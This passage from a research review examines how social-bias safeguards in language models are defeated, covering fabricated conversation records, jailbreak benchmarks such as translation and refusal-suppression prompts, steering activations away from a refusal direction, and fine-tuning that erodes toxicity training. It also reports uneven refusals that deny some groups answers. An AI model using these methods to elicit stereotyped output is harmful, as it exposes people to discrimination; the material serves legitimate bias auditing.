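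These results show that gradient-based search can find inputs that steer a model towards bias. However, GPT-2 had no alignment training, so its weights contained no mitigation for those inputs to overcome.

### Made-up conversations

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (*CoBia*, 2025) tested 11 chat models without using gradients. They collected 2,841 pairs of a social group and a derogatory trait, covering 112 groups, from social media posts and existing stereotype datasets. They gave each model a fabricated conversation in which it seemed to have attributed a trait to the group it was paired with, then asked the model to explain the connection. An unbiased model should reject the claim even though it appears to have made it.

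CoBia has two versions. One adds the fabricated turns to the conversation record and labels them as the model's own, which requires control of that record. The other puts the same conversation into a single user message, which anyone could paste into a chat page. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic judge labelled biased, averaged over six categories of group.

| Model | Asked directly | Pasted conversation | Fabricated record |
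|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.6% | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| Command R 35B | 17.5% | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 21.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 72.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 7.7% | 16.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1% | 13.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 40.8% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.5% | 40.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
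| Gemma 2 27B | 2.3% | 18.7% | 16.2% |

The averages over the 11 models are 14% for direct questions, 38% for the pasted conversation and 45% for the fabricated record. The pasted and fabricated versions have the same content, so control of the record adds about 7 percentage points on average. An ordinary user can therefore get most of the effect by pasting the conversation. The effect of controlling the record varies widely between models, though. It added 40 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 for Phi-4, but four models gave more biased answers to the pasted version. Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect that models trained on conversations with clearly labelled turns put more trust in what the labels attribute to them.

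A provider can block the fabricated record by no longer letting users write the conversation history. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an interface that can keep track of earlier turns, but continued to support the older one, in which the caller supplies them. Withdrawing the older interface would probably do little for GPT-4o mini, which was more vulnerable to the pasted version. This defense also cannot protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model writes the record.

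National origin drew the most biased answers, while race, religion and sexual orientation generally drew fewer. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the 32-billion-parameter model did best, so larger models were not consistently safer.

### Benchmarks of adversarial questions

In *FLEX*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. They took the questions from BBQ and two other stereotype tests, in a format where the right answer is always that there is not enough information. They kept the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly and altered each one so that the model failed in at least three of five attempts. Some changes gave the model a persona, some added instructions that conflict with its safety training, and others reworded the question. They then tested seven other models on the resulting 3,145 items.

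The attacks' success rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. It was 15% for GPT-4o, 18% for Llama 2 13B, 38% for Solar 10.7B, 39% for Mistral 7B, 48% for Llama 3 8B, 53% for Llama 2 7B and 81% for Gemma 7B. The test items were selected because they had defeated GPT-3.5, so these rates do not represent typical attacks.

The success rate can also be misleading because it ignores answers that change from wrong to right. Conflicting instructions made 6% of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, but its overall accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.5%. The same type of attack lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.4% to 19.5%. Gemma 7B had the highest success rate, but it was right only 29% of the time before any attack, slightly worse than guessing among three options, so there were few correct answers to change.

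The most varied test is CLEAR-Bias, from Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*. It has 200 basic prompts in ten categories, such as age, disability and combinations of gender and ethnicity. Each asks the model to choose between two groups or to complete a sentence with one of them. Seven jailbreak techniques with three variants each turn these into another 4,200 prompts. The safety score for a category is

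$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{refused} + \text{balanced}) + (1 - |\text{stereotyped} - \text{counter-stereotyped}|)\big]$$

where each word stands for the share of responses of that kind. Cantini and colleagues counted a category as safe at 0.5 or above and attacked only the safe ones. The final score uses the most damaging attack in each attacked category.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Most damaging attacks | Average loss per attack |
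|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.16 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 0.27 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.39 | −13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.31 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 14% |

A tenth model, GPT-4o mini, scored about 0.2 on ordinary prompts and had no safe categories to attack. Six of the ten models were already below the 0.5 threshold on ordinary prompts, so the fact that all ten ended below it does not by itself show a general failure of alignment under attack. The threshold is also odd, because a model that never refuses and picks one of the two groups at random scores exactly 0.5.

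Taking the worst result also exaggerates the damage. Each category has only 20 basic prompts, so scores vary by chance, and the lowest of many scores will usually be below the starting point even if the attacks do nothing. The average loss is more informative, and it is large for DeepSeek V3, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B became safer on average.

The most effective techniques were translating the prompt into a less widely used language, which reduced safety by 34% on average, and telling the model not to use refusal wording, which reduced it by 30%. Role-playing and promises of a reward had little effect on average. None of these techniques requires access to gradients or control of the record.

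Newer models mostly gave safer answers to ordinary prompts. GPT-4o had a safety score of 0.46, up from 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Phi-4 scored 0.64, up from 0.50 for Phi-3. Resistance to attack improved less consistently. Attacks lowered GPT-4o's score less on average than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but they lowered Phi-4's score, whereas they had raised Phi-3's.

In CoBia, Gemma 2 27B resisted fabricated conversations better than any other model, but the average CLEAR-Bias attack cut its safety score by over a third. Llama 3.1 8B held up best in CLEAR-Bias, yet a fabricated conversation in CoBia nearly tripled its rate of biased answers. On this evidence, it makes little sense to rank model families by general resistance to biased prompting. A model may refuse to choose between two groups and still defend a derogatory claim that it seems to have made earlier.

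### How judge errors change the rates

CoBia and CLEAR-Bias both rely on language models to decide whether an answer is biased. If a judge catches a share s of the biased answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a model with a true rate t gets a measured rate of

$$t\,s + (1 - t)\,f$$

Suppose s is 90% and f is 10%. A model that is biased 5% of the time is measured at 14%, and one that is biased 60% of the time is measured at 58%. The judge almost triples the low rate and hardly changes the high one, so the measured effect of an attack (44 points) is smaller than the true effect (55 points). Such errors cannot account for the large increases in CoBia, but they make the low rates for direct questions less trustworthy.

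Errors that depend on the style of an answer cause more trouble because they can change how models or attacks rank. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared CoBia with a well-known older jailbreak. Their main judge labelled 65% of Gemma 2 27B's answers to the older jailbreak biased. The judges often disagreed about answers to this jailbreak, and many of the disputed answers were vulgar without being biased against the group in question. A judge that looked only at whether the answer supported the biased claim matched the majority of four human readers in 83% of the disputed cases. Style made DeepSeek-V2 look less biased, because it gave long, vague answers that often failed to follow the instructions, and the judges tended to label them unbiased.

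The choice of judge can also change the overall success rate measured for an attack. According to the main judge, at least one version of CoBia worked on Llama 3.3 70B in 85.5% of cases. With Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects risky content, the figure was 48.8%. Granite Guardian agreed poorly with human readers (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good reason to prefer the higher figure, but the human readers agreed with one another only moderately, at about 0.54. Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking for a yes-or-no verdict. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (2025) has GPT-4 grade bias from 0 to 4, where 1 often means that an answer acknowledges a stereotype without reinforcing it. A yes-or-no judge has to label such answers either biased or unbiased.

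Cantini and colleagues chose their judge by testing five models on 800 answers with known labels. DeepSeek V3 classified 87% correctly, and the others between 73% and 81%. Many of the 800 answers followed fixed patterns, so real answers may be harder to classify. DeepSeek V3 also judged its own answers, but they scored low, so there is no sign that it favoured itself. A wider comparison, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), tested 12 kinds of judging bias and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

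Someone who controls a judge model's instructions can also deliberately mislead it. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models to decide whether scenarios from four bias datasets were biased. They added an adversarial system prompt and counted how often a model changed its verdict from biased to unbiased. A targeted version of the prompt changed 22% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts and 10% of Qwen2.5 72B's, but only about 1% of Qwen2.5 14B's. Llama 3.1 8B changed 3%, mainly because it refused to answer half the time. These rates measure whether a model recognises bias, so a model that changes its verdict would not necessarily write anything biased.

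Without the adversarial prompt, Qwen2.5 1.5B missed 4% of the biased scenarios and GPT-4o missed 12%. It would be surprising if such a small model were the better judge. Some small models may have done so well because every scenario in the test counts as biased, so a model that calls everything biased gets a perfect score.

### What access to the weights adds

None of these studies isolates the benefit of white-box access against an aligned model. The closest is Wallace and colleagues' comparison of the full trigger, at 63%, with one word from it, at 2%. The trigger's effect therefore did not come from that word alone, but it is unclear whether gradients were necessary, because nobody tried to get the same output from GPT-2 with carefully written English.

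A proper comparison would test handwritten prompts, fabricated records and inputs found with gradients on the same aligned open-weight model, with the same questions and the same judge. Each method would get the same number of runs, since gradients mainly reduce the number of trials needed. CoBia, FLEX and CLEAR-Bias show that certain inputs make an aligned model more biased, but they also lack a baseline from before alignment, so they can't show whether it becomes as biased as it would have been without the training.

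Gradients could not have added much against the most vulnerable models in these tests. Llama 3.3 70B gave biased answers to 72.5% of the pasted conversations, so any other method could gain at most 27.5 percentage points. Gemma 2 27B gave them to 18.7%, so a gradient search could gain much more there. The same may be true of current models, if they resist handwritten attacks better. The newest chat models in these tests date from around the start of 2025, and even *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models from 2023 and 2024.

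White-box access to one model can also help a user attack another. The GPT-2 trigger worked almost as well on the larger version, so a person who can only query a hosted model might search for a trigger on a similar open-weight model and then try it on the hosted one. Withholding the weights would not fully prevent this, but it does prevent users from directly changing the model's activations while it runs.

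## Biases hidden behind refusals and exposed by changing a model's activations

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many models also decline questions such as which religious group is most likely to produce a terrorist. These refusals are a bias mitigation stored in the weights. They keep the stereotype from the user, but the model may still name one group more often than others when it does answer. Someone who can change the model's activations can make it refuse less often and see which groups it names.

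### Why a refusal counts as fair

BBQ counts "unknown" as the correct answer to its ambiguous questions and multiplies their bias score by the error rate. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that a model can therefore lower its score by answering "unknown" more often. Suppose that when a model names a person, its answer fits the stereotype 75% of the time. If it names a person in 60% of the questions, it scores 0.30, and if it does so in 30%, it scores 0.15, although its preference is equally strong. A model that never names anyone scores 0, however biased its answers would otherwise have been.

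Many tests that score free text discard refusals before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with a history of mental illness. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. On questions about social situations, such as renting a room to the person, it refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 for Americans. An audit that discards refusals would miss this difference.

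Putting the refusals back made matters worse, because the scoring tools that could distinguish between responses mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that the model refused more often therefore appeared to receive fairer treatment. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in refusals may partly reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea, but the user goes without an answer either way.

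### The Silenced Bias Benchmark

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures which groups models choose when they refuse less. The method uses Arditi and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's activations differ consistently between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Subtracting the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused requests gives a direction, much like the difference between group averages that LEACE removes. Steering the activations away from this direction makes the model less likely to refuse.

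Each question in the benchmark names a role, lists ten groups in random order, and asks which group is most likely to excel in that role. The 30 roles include ten each that are positive (a promotable employee), negative (a healthcare scammer) and neutral (a person who drinks water). Combining them with 16 categories of group and ten wordings gives 4,800 questions. Most categories are social, such as race, religion, nationality and body type, but some serve as baselines, including invented words and labels such as "Person A". Himelstein and colleagues ran every question on ten open-weight models with ten versions of the refusal direction and two ways of applying it, for a total of about 100,000 prompts per model.

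An answer was valid if it named exactly one of the ten groups. The table gives the share of questions that got a valid answer in at least one attempt.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 60.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.5% | 99.0% |
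| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.9% | 99.4% |

Steering made a large difference to Llama 2 and the first Qwen models, which had refused most questions on every attempt. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered between 86% and 92% of the questions without steering, so anyone willing to ask a few times could see most of these newer models' preferences.

### How unevenly the models chose

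Himelstein and colleagues treat equal selection as perfectly fair. Their benchmark has ten groups per question, so a fair model would choose each group 10% of the time. A model that chooses one group 46% of the time selects it 4.6 times as often as expected, or 360% more. With five groups, the same 360% would mean choosing one group 92% of the time instead of 20%.

Two other measures take all the groups into account. The demographic-parity difference is the share of the most chosen group minus the share of the least chosen, which extends the parity gap to more than two groups. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up how far every group's share p_g is from the equal share 1/n:

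$$\text{KL} = \sum_{g} p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{1/n}$$

Both are zero when a model chooses all groups equally often.

| Example | Above equal share | Parity difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups: one at 92%, the others at 2% each | 360% | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Ten groups: one at 46%, the others at 6% each | 360% | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The steered models' choices were often heavily skewed toward certain groups. Llama 3.1 8B chose Black people as the most likely to reoffend 56% of the time, and Americans as the strongest job candidates 91% of the time. Qwen 14B's choices were the most skewed overall. It disproportionately chose Muslims as terrorists, and overweight people for most of the negative roles.

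Llama 2 7B was the most even-handed Llama model by parity difference, and Qwen2.5 7B was the most even-handed Qwen model, but no Gemma model was clearly best. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were the most even-handed in their families by KL divergence. Neither size nor release date predicted fairness. All ten models deviated from equal selection by more than chance would explain, but with so many answers, even a slight tendency to name familiar groups would produce that result.

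### Whether steering created the preferences

Changing a model's activations could create a preference instead of exposing one. Himelstein and colleagues made three checks.

Llama 3.1 8B classified all of the prompts used to find the refusal direction as free of social bias and references to identity, so the direction is unlikely to carry a stereotype copied from them. But changing a model's activations to make it more compliant could also affect which of ten groups it names.

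For the second check, they took questions that Llama 2 7B had refused and added either a group it chose after steering or a group it did not choose. When they ran these texts through the unsteered model, the activations for the two kinds of text formed separate clusters. They took this as a sign that the model had the preference before steering. That interpretation is doubtful because the two kinds of text also contain different words. If a steered model keeps choosing "overweight", most of the texts with a chosen group will contain that word, and the activations may separate for that reason alone.

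The third check used BBQ. Steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ambiguous questions only from 73% to 69% and barely changed its bias scores. On a scale from −100 to 100, the race score went from −1.15 to −0.48 and the physical appearance score from 15.51 to 15.13. Himelstein and colleagues then removed the option to decline from the questions. The unsteered model refused 69% of the time, while the steered model refused 37% of the time and showed more extreme biases.

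The stable scores are weak evidence because steering hardly changed the model's behaviour in that version of the test. In the other version, the share of questions answered rose from 31% to 63%, which would double the bias score even if the model's preferences stayed the same. The result is consistent with refusals having hidden a preference, but it doesn't rule out that steering strengthened one.

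The answers were also similar across the ten versions of the refusal direction, with an average overlap of at least 75% between any two. But each version used half of the same pool of 256 harmful prompts, so any side effect of steering would probably appear in all of them.

The newer models allow a more direct test because they already answer most questions. If steering only removes refusals, it should not change those answers. Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction would also help, as a control. Li and colleagues included this control in their study of steering meant to reduce stereotyping, and the random push changed almost nothing. The intended push had large side effects, which varied by model. On questions in six BBQ categories where the text gave the answer, it switched 20.8% of answers to "unknown". Qwen2.5 7B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5% to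 31.8%, while Mistral 7B's hardly changed.

### The comparison with adversarial inputs

Himelstein and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are unsuitable for finding hidden biases because they add biases of their own. They tested a known attack that uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of any prompt. They ran the search twice on the same training examples. The two strings overcame refusals about equally often on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 7B, but the models' preferences clearly differed depending on which string was used. If both strings had only revealed what the model already preferred, the results should have matched.

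This is a good reason not to trust preferences that appear with a single adversarial string. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general, because the comparison covers two strings from one method and none of the handwritten conversations in the previous section. Averaging over many strings might cancel out their individual effects. The benchmark similarly combines ten versions of its refusal direction.

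### Forced choices and equal shares

The benchmark's questions have no good answers. Nobody can tell from a list of races who will reoffend, but a response that explains this without naming one group doesn't count as valid. As with BBQ's bias score, a model that always chose at random would look perfectly fair.

Equal selection is also the wrong standard for some categories. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, chose Vladimir Putin from ten politicians 97% of the time as the one most suited to being a genocidal dictator, citing Crimea and Syria. The measure counts this as 870% above the fair share, although few people would want a model to spread that answer evenly across the ten. Hardt and colleagues raised a similar objection to demographic parity, which also ignores real differences in outcomes. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that later work could compare models against context-dependent distributions.

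Some of the strongest preferences do not follow a familiar stereotype. Llama 2 13B chose non-binary people as the most honest patients 91% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B chose white people 83% of the time as those who sleep at night. A model may settle on one group only because it has to name one.

In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) had Llama 2 7B complete sentences about the jobs of men and women of various races and religions. Without steering, the model gave stereotyped completions to the sentences about gender and refused to complete the ones about race and religion. When Lu and Rimsky steered its activations towards stereotyped answers, it refused more often, including on gender. When they also steered it away from refusing, it produced offensive completions about race and religion.

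When Lu and Rimsky only reduced refusals, the model gave bland completions such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer" and became no more biased. The Silenced Bias Benchmark tested the same model and found clear preferences after steering, but it made the model choose between groups. Lu and Rimsky report only a handful of examples and no rates, so the evidence is suggestive at most. Still, removing a refusal does not necessarily reveal a stereotype if the model is free to say something harmless.

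### Bias in aligned models that do answer

None of this shows whether alignment training left the underlying bias unchanged, because that requires a comparison with the model before the training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for Llama 3 70B. The explicit questions asked the model how much it agreed that "black" goes with, for example, a revolver and "white" with a wallet, while the implicit questions asked it to pair the words itself.

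| Test | Unbiased result | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | about 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative words | about 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment had nearly eliminated the explicit bias and made the implicit bias much worse. Sun and colleagues traced this to how the model interprets "black" and "white". In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words from the word-pairing task into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, while the unaligned one was about equally likely to choose either. They argue that the aligned model does not detect that the task could be about race, so its training against racial bias has no effect.

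They tested this by making the 8B model more aware of race. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a text clearly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%, and explicit bias fell too. The version with the smallest side effects changed only the early layers and reduced stereotyped answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. So techniques that can remove a mitigation can also strengthen one, here by adding information about race instead of erasing it.

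The word-pairing results may reflect associations with colours more than with people. English links "black" with bad things in many phrases that have nothing to do with race, and Sun and colleagues count any pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used names typical of Black and white Americans instead, the aligned 70B model gave the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below the unbiased level. Stereotyped word pairings are also a poor guide to whom a model would hire. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks, including hiring, for biases that the models do not mention in their reasoning. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities.

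Someone with white-box access can still overturn a model's even-handed decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with typically White names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between the two sets and added multiples of it to approved applications with White names. At the strongest setting, nearly all of these approvals became denials. The opposite change had little effect on approved applications with Black names. In Qwen2.5 14B, approvals for Black names were easier to overturn, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped answering coherently.

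As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between two sets of names from the same race, which overturned far fewer decisions. These differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by the same number changed the activations less. The strongest setting was forty times the natural difference between the groups, far beyond what an applicant's name would cause. The experiment shows that someone who controls the activations can make race decisive, but not that race affects the decision on an ordinary application.

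### Whether refusals protect people with query access

People who can only send prompts cannot steer the model, so its refusals protect them from the answers it would otherwise give. Himelstein and colleagues asked Qwen 14B the benchmark's questions repeatedly, and it never gave a valid answer to 87% of them. People who run the model themselves lose this protection if they steer it or download a community version altered to refuse less.

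The protection is often weak even when users only have access to a hosted model. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor, tested seven recent models using only prompts. When they asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two groups should receive authority or resources, it refused 22.9% of the time and chose the stereotyped option in every question it answered. When they asked it to complete sentences about a group, it refused only 1.6% of the time, and 57.4% of its answers were stereotyped.

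Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment redirects bias towards tasks that look less like bias tests. Their figures support only part of this. Refusals were rarer in the less obvious task, but so were stereotypes, which appeared in about 56% of all completions there, compared with up to 77% of decisions in the more obvious task. The two tasks also use different scoring, so the comparison is rough. It is more worrying for users that the model answered most of the openly discriminatory questions.

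Across the seven models, they also refused to fill a blank with a caste more often when the description was negative (8.7%) than when it was positive (1.0%). If a model refuses to call a low caste polluted but readily calls a high caste pure, its answers still rank one above the other.

Refusals also harm the people they are meant to protect. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found that models often refuse reports from people described by a protected attribute, more so for some groups than others, and so lose the information those people provide. Telling a model to be careful made it refuse more and worsened its results, but scoring its trust in reports against verified outcomes reduced the problem.

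An auditor with query access can sometimes avoid refusals by not asking about groups. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives the model a picture as information about the user and then makes an ordinary request, such as writing a story or explaining a term. None of the tested models refused, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although refusals were common on earlier benchmarks. The auditor can then compare responses across users, for example by checking which jobs women and men have in the stories. This doesn't require access to the weights or forcing the model to choose a group.

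## How ordinary fine-tuning changes toxicity and bias

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to do a particular job, such as answering customers' questions or writing better German. They don't mean to change how it treats social groups, and their training examples may not mention any. But many bias mitigations exist only in the values of a model's weights, which fine-tuning changes or adds to. These users could therefore weaken a mitigation without noticing, and there are many more of them than people who fine-tune a model to install a bias.

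### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Around 2020, fine-tuning usually meant turning a general language model into a classifier. A developer took a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, added a new output layer and trained the result on labelled examples. If someone could remove the bias from the pretrained model first, developers would not each have to remove it from their own classifiers.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by training RoBERTa to detect hate speech with a bias mitigation in place, then discarding the output layer and fine-tuning the rest on other data with no mitigation. Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because of the group they mention. The mitigation therefore penalised the model for relying on group names, measured by how much deleting the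 name changed the prediction.

The remaining bias was measured on 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For each group name, the false positive rate on sentences containing that name was compared with the overall rate, and the differences were added up. The training sentences came from the social network Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Training before the final fine-tuning | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
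|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Without mitigation | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| With mitigation | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but mitigation during the final fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The effect of the early mitigation is the difference between the second and third rows. The mitigation reduced bias by over 40% when both stages used Gab posts. When the data came from different sites, it made a difference of less than 2 points, which is within the variation between runs, and most of the improvement came from the extra training. Jin and colleagues concluded that mitigation effects transfer. Their evidence is good when the two stages use similar data but fairly weak otherwise.

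They also suggest why a correction might last. After the mitigation, the model relied little on group names, and small changes to its weights hardly affected that reliance, so ordinary training had little immediate effect on it. Keeping the corrected weights fixed and training only the new output layer increased bias in two of three tests and made the classifiers less accurate.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, were less optimistic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the original biography used "he" instead of "she". They then repeated the fine-tuning after subtracting the gender directions from RoBERTa's word embeddings, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with older embeddings. This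 weakened RoBERTa's associations between occupations and pronouns before fine-tuning, but the disparity for surgeons was the same afterwards. Even a version that started from random weights learned a very similar pattern of disparities from the biographies alone.

A regression supported this. Occupations with a 10% higher share of "she" biographies had a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing RoBERTa's own pronoun bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. However, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the disparities. The counts are probably a proxy for differences in how people write about men and women, which remain after balancing.

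The two studies conflict less than they seem to, and Steed and colleagues say that their results tend to support those of Jin and colleagues. Jin's team corrected how a classifier made its decisions and then trained a similar classifier. Steed's team corrected associations between words in a model that had not yet learned any task. A correction plausibly lasts longer if the later training requires the same behaviour. In both studies, the final fine-tuning mattered more than what came before it.

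### Toxicity after training on Dolly

A user who fine-tunes a chat model starts with one that the developer has already trained to avoid abusive text. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how much of that training's effect remains after ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train six small open-weight chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers from Databricks. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising text, and has no intentionally toxic content. They made one pass through the data, using a single modest graphics processor through Google's Colab service.

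They then gave every model the same 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of openings for a model to continue, and another thousand came from the most toxic part of that collection. The last 400 were about race, gender, age and religion, with 100 prompts on each. The models wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and a hate speech classifier labelled the outputs. The table gives the toxicity rate over all 2,400 prompts.

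| Model | Before chat training | Chat version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' chat training had reduced toxicity in all four models that allow a comparison. Fine-tuning on Dolly undid 90% of that reduction in Gemma-2-2B and 86% in Llama-3.1-8B, and it left Gemma-2B well above its rate before chat training. Llama-2-7B's rate instead fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. It had been the most toxic of the six chat versions, so there was less improvement for fine-tuning to undo.

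A mitigation counts as defeated only if the model is also still useful. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this, but they trained the models on ordinary instructions with a common method, so there is little reason to think the models had stopped working.

Most of the new toxic text came in response to toxic prompts. Gemma-2B's toxic responses rose from 26 to 211, and 131 of the additional 185 followed prompts from the most toxic set. On the random prompts, the share of its responses that were toxic rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. Someone who asks such a model polite, routine questions, such as ones about invoices, would probably see a much smaller change than the overall rate suggests.

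The results for individual groups are harder to interpret because each group has only 100 prompts. At that sample size, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 4% to 10% on the gender prompts and fell from 9% to 6% on the religion prompts, but neither change is strong evidence by itself. Combining the results from all six models gives more reliable estimates.

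| Topic of prompt | Toxic responses from the chat versions | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 19 of 600 | 50 of 600 |
| Gender | 30 of 600 | 57 of 600 |
| Religion | 31 of 600 | 52 of 600 |
| Age | 16 of 600 | 29 of 600 |

Toxicity increased on all four topics, most on race. Each topic had only 100 different prompts, each given to six models, so the ranking of the topics could easily change with other prompts. The rates also do not directly measure unequal treatment, because a model that insults every group equally often is toxic but has no gap between groups.

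Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may forget the developer's training, in which case their rates should return to what they were before that training. Or they may pick up habits from the new data, in which case all models trained on Dolly should end up with similar rates. The results partly fit both explanations. The six rates moved closer together, ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B came close to their rates from before the developer's training, but Gemma-2B overshot its own by 3.8 points, which forgetting alone does not explain. Longer training on several datasets would help separate the two explanations.

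### Models that other people have fine-tuned

Many users download a model that somebody else has already adapted. For each chat model, Hawkins and colleagues tested two such variants from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They chose from the most downloaded variants, excluding those that only compress the original.

| Chat model | Toxicity rate | Variant | Toxicity rate |
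|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | Uncensored | 10.0% |
| | | Guanaco | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | Chinese-Chat | 5.5% |
| | | SauerkrautLM (German) | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | Orca | 6.7% |
| | | Customer support | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | Abliterated (altered to refuse less) | 0.8% |
| | | EZO | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | Moxoff | 10.0% |
| | | Alpaca-style | 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | Italian | 4.8% |
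| | | Japanese | 3.6% |

The rate went up in eight of the twelve variants and down in four, and most of the changes were small. A variant's stated purpose did not reliably predict its toxicity. The uncensored Llama was more toxic, as expected, but the Gemma variant altered to refuse less was hardly more toxic than the original. This agrees with Lu and Rimsky's finding that a model which stops refusing may say something bland. The largest increase, 6.5 points, was in the Moxoff variant of Phi-3, whose name does not suggest higher toxicity.

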